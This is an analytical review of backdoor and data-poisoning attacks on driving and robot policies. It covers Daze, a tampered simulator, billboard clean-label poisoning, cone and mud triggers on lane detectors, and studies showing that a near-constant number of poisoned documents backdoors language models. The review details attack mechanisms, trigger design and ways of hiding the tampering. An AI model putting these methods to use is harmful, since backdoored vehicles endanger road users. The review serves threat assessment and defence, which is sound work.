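Many simulators only receive actions and return the next state, and the developer's own code computes the rewards. Someone who publishes a tampered simulator of this kind can neither see nor change the rewards, so none of the reward-based attacks would work. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, showed that the publisher can plant a backdoor anyway. Their attack, called Daze, works as follows:

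1. In an ordinary step, the simulator carries out the policy's action. With a small probability, it adds the trigger to the next observation.
2. The policy chooses an action in response, and the simulator compares it with the target action.
3. If the two are close enough, the simulator doesn't carry out the action. It returns the same scene without the trigger, and the policy carries on driving.
4. If they differ, the simulator replaces the policy's choices with random actions for several steps. The further the policy was from the target action, the longer this lasts.

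The simulator also alters the observations during the random period, for example by adding noise, so that the policy doesn't associate the bad results with ordinary scenes. The developer's code correctly scores everything that happens, but the training program attributes those scores to the actions the policy chose, when the simulator carried out different ones.

The attacks therefore need very different kinds of access:

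| Attack | What the attacker uses | What the attacker changes | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues | Each step as it happens | Observations, rewards and optionally actions | 0.025% of steps |
| Stop-and-Go | The finished controller and its data | Retraining samples and weights | About 1% of retraining samples |
| SleeperNets | Records of finished drives | Observations and rewards | Up to 0.5% of steps |
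| Q-Incept | Records of finished drives | Observations, actions and rewards | Up to 10% of steps |
| Daze | The policy's actions | Observations and the actions carried out | 0.3–1% of steps, plus the random ones |

#### Why obeying pays

Suppose a robot is waiting at a junction while another robot crosses. A collision deducts 100 points, and careful driving from this position yields 150 points on average. The trigger appears, and the target action is to accelerate.

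If the policy chooses to accelerate, the altered simulator returns the same scene without the trigger. The robot hasn't moved, so the policy can still earn its 150 points, one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, accelerating is worth

$$0.99 \times 150 = 148.5$$

If the policy brakes, which would be the right decision, the simulator makes random moves instead. Suppose these cause a collision 20% of the time and otherwise leave the robot in a position worth 145 points. Braking is then worth

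$$0.2 \times (-100) + 0.8 \times 145 = 96$$

The policy earns 52.5 points more by accelerating, so training favours acceleration whenever the trigger is present. In an unaltered simulator, accelerating might cause a collision 90% of the time and be worth about −75 points. The policy cannot learn this, because the altered simulator never carries out an acceleration that follows the trigger.

The gap depends on how much harm the random moves do. On an empty road they might do very little, so the policy would learn much less from those scenes than from a busy junction.

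#### What the proof assumes

Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if it does better than choosing an action at random in every state:

$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a \sim U}\big[Q_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

Here $U$ is the uniform distribution over actions. The proof assumes that for any policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy does better, so random behaviour is never part of the best solution. It also requires that triggered observations never occur in ordinary driving.

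Under these assumptions, the best policy in the altered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, it drives as well as the best policy from a clean simulator. Real training only approximates the best policy, so the proof doesn't guarantee a 100% attack success rate.

The assumption that random behaviour is harmful suits driving well, since random steering is dangerous almost anywhere. Rathbun and colleagues add that the assumption needn't hold in every state, as long as random moves can lead to a state where they do harm. The requirement about triggers is harder to meet on a road, where an ordinary object may resemble the trigger.

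#### Results against earlier attacks

The researchers compared Daze with the two older attacks, which they had adapted to continuous actions such as wheel speeds. The trigger appeared in 1% of steps. An attack counted as successful if every part of the policy's action was within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Simulated task | Daze | Kiourti and colleagues, adapted | SleeperNets, adapted |
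|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% |
| Hopping robot | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% |
| Reaching arm | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| Robot at a junction | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Robot carrying a ball | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% |

The older attacks may have scored low partly because of how the researchers adapted them. In four Atari games with discrete actions, SleeperNets and Q-Incept succeeded in 99–100% of cases, slightly more often than Daze at 98–99.9%. Unlike Daze, however, they could change the rewards.

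At the junction, SleeperNets succeeded more often than Daze but damaged the policy's normal driving. Without the trigger, policies poisoned by SleeperNets scored 159 on average, compared with 227 for Daze and 238 for a clean policy. SleeperNets' scores also varied greatly between training runs, so the average probably combines some nearly normal policies with some that failed badly.

The 1% rate understates how much Daze changes. At the junction, the simulator replaced the robot's actions with random ones in another 2.3% of steps, bringing the total to about 3.3%. For the hopping robot, these random steps added only 0.3%. Success with the hopping robot was 87% at a trigger rate of 0.25% and 86% at 2%. The researchers tested no rate below 0.25%.

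Daze also worked with two other training algorithms, which matters because the publisher of a simulator can't know which algorithm a developer will use. Its success rate was close to 100% in all three tasks tested with one of them, and ranged from 74% to 97% in two Atari games with the other.

### The robot at the junction

Rathbun and colleagues then transferred the junction policy to a TurtleBot2, a small wheeled robot. The robot approached a mock intersection while a second robot arrived from the side, paused for a random time and then either crossed or turned. The first robot had to wait until its way was clear. The trigger was a piece of foam hanging from the ceiling in front of the first robot's camera.

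The robot waited and crossed safely without the foam, but drove forward and hit the other robot when the foam was in view. A second type of robot, which had to carry a ball on a plate to a table, turned sharply when it saw the trigger, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball. The researchers believe these are the first reinforcement learning backdoors to work on real robots.

The physical tests show that the transfer can work, but not how often. The published evidence is videos, plus speed measurements from two runs of each task. The 92.3% and 93.2% success rates come from the simulator.

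The conditions also made the transfer easier than it would be for a car. The researchers built the simulated and real junctions to be almost identical, with plain walls that hid the background, and varied the trigger's position and size during training. The robot's depth camera measured distance, which removed most differences in colour, texture and lighting. A car's policy would have to learn the trigger from simulated images and then recognise it through colour cameras in rain, low sun and darkness.

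### From the robot to a car

Academic researchers often train driving policies in free simulators such as CARLA, MetaDrive or SUMO. An attacker could publish a modified copy of one of these or a useful add-on for it. A company that develops its own simulator would be exposed mainly to a dishonest employee or a tampered third-party component. Some driving simulators compute the reward, so an attacker who publishes one could change the reward directly and wouldn't need Daze.

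Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, because developers can inspect the code. The simplest form of Daze should be easy to spot, since the program has to compare the policy's action with a fixed target and switch to random actions if they differ, and simulating the physics of driving doesn't require this comparison. But the researchers suggest that an attacker could hide it among the features for domain randomisation, in which a simulator varies images and disturbs actions to prepare a policy for the real world. Public code also protects only those who check that the program they run matches it. A world model used as a simulator would be even harder to inspect, because its behaviour comes from learned weights rather than readable rules.

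The policy's behaviour during training could also reveal the attack. If the trigger were in 1% of steps and the policy made ten decisions a second, the trigger would appear about once every ten seconds of simulated driving. Each time the policy obeyed, the log would show a command to accelerate but no change in speed. Rathbun and colleagues point out that developers may run thousands of simulated drives at once, far more than anyone could watch. Software could compare the commands with the car's movements, but it would have to distinguish the attack from the deliberate disturbances. It would also need to run from the beginning of training, because the random moves become rarer as the policy learns to obey. By the end of training, the robot's score at the junction was only about 5% below that of a clean policy, a difference a developer might easily put down to chance.

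The way companies train driving policies creates a further obstacle. Rathbun and colleagues' policies learned from scratch and tried many actions during training. A driving policy that has already learned by imitation may rarely try unusual actions, and it can't learn that the target action avoids the random moves unless it tries something close to that action. The random periods last longer for actions further from the target, which helps guide the policy towards it, but each action in these tests consisted of at most six numbers, and only two for the robot at the junction. A policy that plans a whole path has far more possibilities to search.

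Real driving data could weaken the backdoor, although the study didn't test this. If half of all training steps came from real logs, a 1% poisoning rate in the simulator would fall to 0.5% overall. The real logs would contain no examples of the trigger, so they wouldn't directly teach the policy to ignore it. However, the policy might learn to tell simulated images from real ones and respond to the trigger only in the simulator. The order of training probably matters too. Training on real data after the simulator stage might erase some of the backdoor, as further training on clean images did in Ni and colleagues' vision-language models. If the simulator stage comes last, as it does when developers use reinforcement learning to refine an imitation policy, there is no later training to weaken the backdoor.

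## Attacks through the road and tests on real vehicles

An attacker who can change only objects beside the road must rely on the company's own cars to record the poisoned data. An attacker who poisons the data digitally still needs the trigger to work on the road later, when a moving car has to detect it as distance and light change.

Most research does not address the first problem. According to *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), backdoor attacks usually insert the trigger by editing images. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) points out that using a real object as the trigger avoids this editing, but the attacker in its threat model still has to add the photographs to the dataset.

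### Billboards that match the traffic light

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, designed an attack that needs no access to the dataset. The target is a network that reads traffic lights. It has learned to do so in one town, and its developer is retraining it in a second town where the lights look different. The attacker installs electronic billboards, or rents advertising space on them, next to some of the second town's lights. The attack then has two stages:

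1. While the company collects data, each billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. An honest worker labels every light correctly.
2. Once the retrained network is in use, the attacker changes which picture goes with which colour.

This is clean-label poisoning, with pictures that predict the colour as well as the light itself does.

Patel and colleagues tested the attack in CARLA, using one town with 24 traffic lights and a second with 37. In the second town, they collected 12,400 images of each light colour, all from within 35 metres of a light. Before retraining, the network was 99.6% accurate in the first town but 65.5% accurate in the second, which gave the developer a good reason to retrain it. Retraining on clean data raised accuracy in the second town to 98.25%, even though the test images included billboards, so the billboards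 did little harm to a network that had never learned to use them.

The table shows the accuracy after poisoned retraining, once the attacker had changed the pictures.

| Lights with billboards in training | Same locations in the test | New locations | Billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% | 60% |
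| 37 of 37 | 34% | – | 35% |

Billboards at three traffic lights, 8% of the town's total, lowered the network's accuracy by 21 percentage points. Adding fifteen more lowered it by only another 15 points. The attack was weaker at new locations, especially when few lights had billboards in training, so part of what the network learned was specific to the junctions with billboards in training.

Guessing among three colours would also score about 34%. But a network that relied only on the pictures would have scored 0%, because every picture in the test was paired with the wrong colour. So the lights themselves probably still influenced some of the tested network's answers.

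The test also left out the most dangerous mistake, which is reading a red light as green. Red lights appeared with the picture the network had learned for yellow, yellow lights with the one for green, and green lights with the one for red, so a network that followed the pictures would mistake red for yellow. An attacker could easily pair the pictures and lights differently, but Patel and colleagues didn't report how often each colour was misread.

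Retraining less of the network limited the damage. With billboards at 18 lights, accuracy across the town was 78% when the developer retrained only the last layers, which hold about a fifth of the weights, and 62% when the developer retrained the whole network.

No car drove in these tests, and the network was a classifier rather than a driving policy. In behavioural cloning, the driver's braking would serve as the label, and the billboards could coincide with it just as well. A policy would also see other cues, such as a queue of stopped cars or traffic crossing ahead, which might make it rely less on both the light and the billboard, but nobody appears to have tested this.

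### One town in a national dataset

In Patel and colleagues' scenario, the developer retrained the network on the second town alone. A company operating nationally would more likely mix that town's images with many others. If the town's 37,200 images made up 1% of the dataset, billboards at three lights would affect about 0.08% of the images instead of 8%.

The larger dataset would also weaken the network's training towards using the pictures. With cross-entropy loss, an image raises the network's score for the correct colour with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that colour. If $p$ is 0.65, the strength is 0.35. A network that had learned from lights in a hundred towns might already give the correct colour a probability of 0.99, which would reduce the strength to 0.01. Each poisoned image would then push the network towards using the pictures about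 35 times less strongly.

However, a weaker link might remain, because if the pictures appear nowhere else, images from other towns contain no counterexamples. Developers also tend to look for places where their models fail, and a network that misreads a third of a town's lights would stand out. If the company responded by collecting extra data there or fine-tuning on that town, it would recreate much of the original experiment.

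A search for later work found no study that tested the attack on a mixed or national dataset. In any case, the trigger works only where the attacker controls a billboard, which would limit the attacker's reach. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no incident of a poisoning attack of any kind reported in the media or in earlier research.

### Traffic cones and lane markings

Tests on real vehicles have mostly used digitally poisoned data and a physical trigger. They also involve older kinds of system, in which a separate lane detector finds the lane boundaries in the camera image and a controller follows them. An end-to-end driving model may have no separate lane detector.

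In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assumed that the attacker was a data vendor or annotation company. The attacker could poison a small part of the dataset but didn't control training or know which detector the developer would use. They pasted two traffic cones, in a particular arrangement, into some of the 3,626 training images and changed the lane labels to point in the wrong direction.

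Poisoning 20 images, or 0.6% of the dataset, turned the predicted direction by 16–25° on average, depending on the detector. The same cones caused errors of only 1–3° in clean detectors. These angles appear to be measured in the camera image, where perspective distorts them, so they don't measure how sharply a car would turn.

In a second version of the attack, the labels looked correct to anyone checking the full-size images. Developers usually shrink images before training, so the researchers altered some images to show an ordinary road at full size but a different scene once shrunk. The new scene contained the cones and a road that bent the other way, so the label no longer matched. To use this method, the attacker has to know or guess how the developer shrinks images.

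Han and colleagues tried the attack on a small unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo development car, in a parking area and on an ordinary road. When the cones were present, the ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left one, turned left and hit roadside trees. The paper gives no driving outcome for the Apollo car and no number of runs for either vehicle. Its introduction mentions a success rate of about 96%, but an appendix reports very low success for every detector on the conventional measure. Han and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading because it counts all the lane boundaries, while their attack changes only the car's own lane.

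#### When the cones move

In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the cone attack and edited the test images to change one condition at a time. They compared the cone attack with their own, which used irregular patches of mud-coloured pixels at random places in the image. Both attacks poisoned 10% of the training images, with false labels that shifted the lanes sideways. The attack success rate here is the share of lane points that the detector placed within 20 pixels of the false position.

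| Change in the test image | Cones | Mud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 94% |
| Trigger in another position | 55% | 87% |
| Different viewpoint | 64% | 94% |
| Different size | 93% | 93% |
| Sunlight | 51% | 92% |
| Shadow | 52% | 94% |
| Rain | 79% | 94% |
| Snow | 60% | 92% |

An attack that has no effect seems to score roughly 50%. Across all four detectors, the weakest results cluster around 51–53%, and one detector scored about 53% with a simple white patch even when nothing else in the image changed. If this reading is right, the cones almost completely stopped working in sunlight, in shadow or in a new position.

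The mud trigger was more reliable because the detector had learned it in many shapes, positions and kinds of light. In an indoor test, a toy car left its lane in 90–95% of runs with mud stickers on the track, 75–85% with dirt on the lens and 5–10% with neither. Each figure comes from 20 runs. The car travelled at 1 km/h on a straight track, so its camera had far longer to register the stickers than a camera on a real road would.

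But real cars drive through mud and get dirt on their lenses, so ordinary driving could activate this backdoor.

#### A trigger that looks natural

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, describes a newer version of the attack. It uses an image-editing model to add realistic mud or cones to training images in places where changes most affect the detector. The attacker has the training data and knows which detector the developer will use, but the developer does the training.

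On images from CULane, a dataset that includes busy city streets, the attack shifted the lanes with a success rate of 74% at a 10% poisoning rate and 64% at a 1% poisoning rate. The 1% setting used 177 poisoned images, which implies a training set of about 17,700, but the paper lists 88,000 training images for CULane.

The researchers then photographed real cones at four closed-road sites, by day and at night. The success rate on these 100 photographs was 57%. When they used software to add rain, blur or obstructions, the rate fell to 45–49%, which they describe as a slight drop. The supplement to *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* reports a 62% success rate on 50 real images with mud. Neither source reports a clean detector's results on the same images, so we can't tell how much of the error came from the backdoor. The researchers report no test in which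 a car followed the false lanes.

### The commercial vehicle that hit cardboard boxes

In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a pre-release commercial self-driving vehicle, whose vendor they couldn't name because of a confidentiality agreement. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo turned a person's instruction into a short program that controlled the vehicle. GPT-3.5-turbo is now a very old model, and this set-up differs greatly from a learned driving policy.

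The researchers altered six of the twelve example programs they gave GPT-3.5 to imitate. They did not poison any driving data or train a model. When the instruction contained a word such as "slowly", the model added a call to an innocent-looking function supplied by the attacker. Hidden code in this function changed the vehicle's behaviour if the camera detected a certain picture. The attacker therefore needed to influence both the examples and the vehicle's software.

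In a closed test area, Liu and colleagues told the vehicle to drive slowly straight ahead and stop behind a cardboard box. They ran the test ten times with the A4-sized picture and ten times without it. The vehicle stopped in time in every run without the picture. It recognised the picture in eight of the other ten runs and hit the box in all eight. They blame distance and viewing angle for the two runs in which the vehicle did not recognise the picture. In three of the crashes, the vehicle began to warn and brake only in the last half-second.

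With only ten runs, the true success rate could be from about 45% to 97%. The experiment also provides little evidence about poisoned training data, because the hidden code was written in advance and needed only an ordinary object detector to find the picture. However, it shows that a small roadside picture can go unrecognised even in a controlled test where everything else works.

### How the road changes a trigger

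Real objects have activated backdoors in other experiments, including Ni and colleagues' photographs of balloons and Rathbun and colleagues' indoor robot test. It is much harder to control what a car's cameras record on a public road.

Distance determines how large the trigger looks. In a simple camera model, an object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ covers

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With $f = 1{,}000$, an A4 sheet 0.21 metres wide covers 4 pixels at 50 metres and 21 pixels at 10 metres. A billboard 4 metres wide covers 80 pixels at 50 metres. Size matters a great deal to a backdoor. When Liao and colleagues reduced their mud trigger from 40 pixels across to 10, its success rate fell from 74% to 32%.

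A small trigger may also be visible to a moving car's camera for too short a time. If the sheet stands 3 metres to the side of the car's path and the camera's view extends 30° to each side, the sheet leaves the picture when it is about 5 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, it is at least 20 pixels wide for only about 0.4 seconds, or four decisions for a policy that makes ten a second. A larger object would stay recognisable for longer, but people would notice it more easily.

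Changes in viewpoint stretch a flat picture and alter the apparent arrangement of separate objects, such as the two cones. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), triggers with a fixed pattern became unreliable as the researchers varied the viewing angle from 15° to 165° and the distance from 1 to 5 metres. They got better results by training the backdoor on the general features of a basketball and then using a real basketball as the trigger. Sun, shadow and darkness add another difficulty by changing the colours the camera records.

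Attackers can prepare for these changes by varying the trigger in the training data. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) varies the trigger's size to imitate distance, and *DETOUR* (2026) uses views of a real mug from different angles. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) tested everyday objects as triggers in 19 real videos and found that the backdoor withstood changes in distance, angle, movement and lighting. In those attacks, however, the attacker supplied either the trained model or a pretrained model that the developer then fine-tuned, which gave them more control than someone who supplies only data.

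#### More than one sensor

Using several cameras can make the attack harder or easier. A trigger may be visible only in the front camera, in which case the policy's response depends on how it learned to combine the views. But a real object looks consistent in every camera that can see it, while a digital attacker would have to edit all the overlapping views to match.

A laser scanner measures distance and reflected laser light, so it detects a printed picture as little more than a flat sheet. *BadFusion* (2024) attacks object detectors that combine camera and laser data by altering only the camera images, which it describes as non-trivial. *MOBA* (2025) targets the laser scanner instead, with a trigger whose material reflects laser light in a particular way. The attacker attaches the trigger to a car, and nearby vehicles with the backdoor fail to detect that car accurately. Both papers attack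 object detection, so they don't show what a complete driving policy would do.

#### Cars as triggers

Chen and colleagues chose manoeuvres as triggers partly because pixel patterns are unreliable in complex driving scenes. A driving system already has to locate other vehicles from many angles, at many distances and in bad weather. If it does this well, a trigger based on their positions should still work under lighting changes that would spoil a printed image. Both cameras and laser scanners can detect such a trigger.

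Getting the cars into position at the right moment is difficult, because the attackers don't control the victim's speed or lane and other traffic may block them. They also have to repeat the manoeuvre for every victim, whereas a billboard can affect each passing car without the attackers being there.

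## Does the share of poisoned data matter, or the number of samples?

Nearly every driving experiment reports its poisoning rate from one dataset, usually a small one. Suppose 100 poisoned clips plant a backdoor in a policy trained on 10,000 clips. If the attack depends on the share of poisoned clips, here 1%, an attacker would need 100,000 of them to poison a company's dataset of ten million, and collecting more data would itself be a defence. If it depends on the number, the same 100 clips would still be enough, at a share of 0.001%. More data would then offer no protection, and each new source would give the attacker another opportunity to insert poisoned clips.

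The truth could also lie in between. If $k$ is the smallest number of poisoned items that works and $N$ is the size of the dataset, the relationship might look like

$$k \propto N^{\alpha}$$

With α = 1 the share decides, and with α = 0 the number does.

### 250 documents at every size

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose,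 followed by a fixed trigger string and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the string appears.

The measure of success was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that could have come next at each point in the text. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

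| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The experiments tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the minimum needed for the attack to work is known only to lie between 100 and 250 at each model size. It could therefore have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 while the training text grew 22-fold, which would put α at about 0.3 at most. α is probably lower, because models of different sizes responded similarly to the same number of poisoned documents.

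Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden some of the dilution from the extra text. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and this fourfold range had little effect.

In an experiment that used less compute, the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. Each poisoned sample was less effective when many were in the same training batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, however many samples each step contains.

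The number a model *sees* is not always the number in the dataset. If training takes $S$ steps with $b$ items in each, the model sees about

$$S\,b\,\frac{k}{N}$$

poisoned items. When the model goes through the data exactly once, $Sb = N$ and it sees all $k$ of them, whatever the size of the dataset. But a driving company might keep the length of training fixed while its dataset grows tenfold. The policy would then see poisoned clips a tenth as often, and the share would matter again.

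#### Fine-tuning and learning rate

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

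They summarised these runs with a fitted formula, in which $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, a hundredfold increase in $n$ adds only about five examples to the number an attacker needs. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

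The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of data. With 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. In another model, whose learning rate declined during training, poisoned examples concentrated at the end of training mostly failed.

That other model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers trained to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. A hundred times more clean data again made little difference, but this result is weaker evidence than it looks. The training data always contained as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and the added data was all harmless questions, so almost none of it contradicted the backdoor. Driving data grows differently, because ten times as much driving includes roughly ten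 times as many red lights and pedestrians.

#### When 250 is not enough

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried to plant a more demanding behaviour, in which a software agent issues an attacker's command even after three further stages of clean training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a model with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. With 200 times as many documents, or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the figure was 20%. Each result comes from a single training run, and a run at an intermediate rate had a slightly lower figure than the one with 2,500 documents, so the low figures are noisy.

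Hu and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed in this comparison, so they didn't test whether the number of poisoned samples needed grows with the dataset. But they showed that the number depends heavily on the behaviour. A driving backdoor that has to survive later training and produce a plausible manoeuvre is probably closer to their case than to a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish.

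### What theory predicts

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned sample can be enough to plant a backdoor in some simple models. The simplest is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by the sign of the sum. The attacker picks a random direction in the space of possible inputs and adds one sample far along it. With thousands of input values, a random direction is almost at right angles to every clean sample, so the clean data has little influence on the weights in that direction and the poisoned sample can set them. The attacker can later shift any input far in the same direction to make the classifier give the answer they want.

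The guarantee holds if the length $r$ of the poisoned sample satisfies

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of clean samples and $R$ is an upper limit on their length. τ limits how closely any of them aligns with the attacker's direction, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for perfect alignment. $C$ is a training setting that controls how closely the classifier fits its data.

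If τ = 0.1, $C$ = 1 and lengths are measured so that $R$ = 1, the poisoned sample has to be about 100 times as long as the longest clean one to guarantee success against 1,000 clean samples, and 100,000 times as long against a million. One poisoned sample is enough for a dataset of any size, but the length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the dataset. A camera image can't grow like this because its pixels have a maximum brightness.

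The exception is a direction in which every clean sample has a value of zero, such as a pixel that is always black. Then τ can be zero, and the required length is $1/\sqrt{C}$ regardless of the dataset's size.

The attacker must know the size of the dataset, limits on the inputs and outputs, the type of model and how the developer trains it, but doesn't have to see any clean samples. For neural networks, the proof also requires very wide layers and more knowledge of the trained model. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a developer would notice the poisoned sample.

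In experiments on seven datasets with 1,000 to 50,000 training samples, poison much weaker than the theorem requires still worked. In three of the datasets, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean one. But on small colour photographs, the change that activated the backdoor was about four times as large as the largest image in the dataset, which no roadside object could produce.

#### A lethal dose

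Another theory predicts that the share matters. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean samples to get a certain prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned samples in a training set of $N$. The intuition is that if one sample in $n$ is poisoned, any $n$ samples the method learns from will contain about one poisoned sample. If a task needs 1,000 clean clips, the limit is around 10 poisoned clips in a dataset of 10,000 and around 10,000 in a dataset of ten million.

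They proved this for several simplified classification tasks, but not in general. The conjecture also describes the best possible defence, and ordinary training may be much less robust. One defence that approaches the limit splits the data into separate groups, trains a model on each and combines their outputs by vote. A poisoned sample can corrupt only the model trained on its group, so the attacker has to poison a large share of the groups. Ten million clips in groups of 1,000 would give 10,000 models. Training one policy on all the data doesn't provide this protection.

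One of the proved cases suggests how the conjecture and the language-model results can both be right. In this case, the inputs have nothing in common, so a model can only memorise the answer to each. The limit $N/n$ is then roughly the average number of clean examples per input. To change the answer to one input, an attacker has to compete only with the clean examples of that input, not the rest of the dataset.

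A fixed number of poisoned samples could be enough if the trigger never appears in normal data, because even a huge dataset would contain no clean examples to counteract them. If the trigger resembles everyday objects, the number of counteracting clean examples grows with the dataset, so the attacker needs more poisoned samples.

#### Damaging everything

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, define such an attacker's budget as a fraction of the training set and found that earlier attacks of this kind were weak against deep networks. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corrupted data. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text,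 Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

In this formula, $C$ is a constant. With a fixed number of poisoned items, ε shrinks as the dataset grows. If $a$ were 1, ten times as much data would cut the damage to a tenth. Under standard smoothness assumptions, Halder and colleagues show that $a$ should be 2, which would cut it to a hundredth. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length. Larger datasets should therefore protect against general damage, even if they don't protect against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

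### Published rates in hours of driving

If the share matters, an attacker would need to poison a great deal of driving data to reach the published rates. The table applies these rates to an open dataset of 1,727 hours and to the 80,000 hours of internal data used to train Alpamayo-R1. The last row shows a fixed number of clips for comparison.

| Amount of poison | Where the rate comes from | Open dataset, 1,727 hours | Internal data, 80,000 hours |
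|---|---|---|---|
| 2.31% | Frames in Kalra and colleagues' racing game | 40 hours | 1,850 hours |
| 5% | Sequences in the attack on trajectory prediction | 86 hours | 4,000 hours |
| 10% | Records or trajectories in offline reinforcement learning | 173 hours | 8,000 hours |
| 250 clips of 20 seconds | No driving study | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours |

The first three rows treat a share of the items as the same share of driving time, which can be badly wrong. If an attacker marks only one second of each poisoned 20-second clip, they would have to tamper with 46% of the clips, or nearly 800 hours of the open dataset, to reach 2.31% of all frames.

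Trajectory rates can also overstate the share of driving time that is poisoned. If poisoned trajectories are a quarter as long as normal ones, 10% of trajectories is 2.7% of the driving time, or about 47 hours. The attacker may also have to supply data that the rate doesn't count, such as the near misses in Chen and colleagues' attack.

The tiny poisoned share from language models, 0.00016%, also can't be applied directly to driving data. In the open dataset, it would be ten seconds of driving, or half a clip.

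### Does the language result carry over?

The number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share in driving data too, mainly because ordinary clips would seldom contain a rare trigger, so adding more of them would do little to counteract the poisoned ones. A large driving model may also need fewer poisoned examples than a small one, as larger language models seem to.

A handful of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, at least when the dataset is small. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a vision-language-action model to pick up a toy brick with a real robot arm. They added up to three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones, using an unusual word in the instruction as the trigger. With three poisoned episodes, the arm never completed the task when the word was present and moved towards a fixed position instead. Without the word, it succeeded about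 half the time, as it did before the poisoning.

One poisoned episode cut the success rate with the trigger word to 6.7%. But the trigger word alone reduced the clean model's success rate to 27.8%, so the poison caused only part of the drop.

Bühler and Schutera then considered a community collection of about 22,900 robot episodes. They estimated that an attacker would need to poison about 230 of them, assuming the 1% share has to stay the same. If the number of poisoned episodes matters instead, three might be enough. They call this an open question.

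#### What driving data does differently

A fixed number of poisoned samples could be less effective in driving data than in text, because neighbouring video frames are almost identical. Two hundred poisoned frames from one clip contain the trigger in one place and one kind of light, so they are closer to one example than to 200 separate documents. Patel and colleagues' billboards, for instance, had less effect at new locations. Clips from different places are therefore more comparable to documents than individual frames are.

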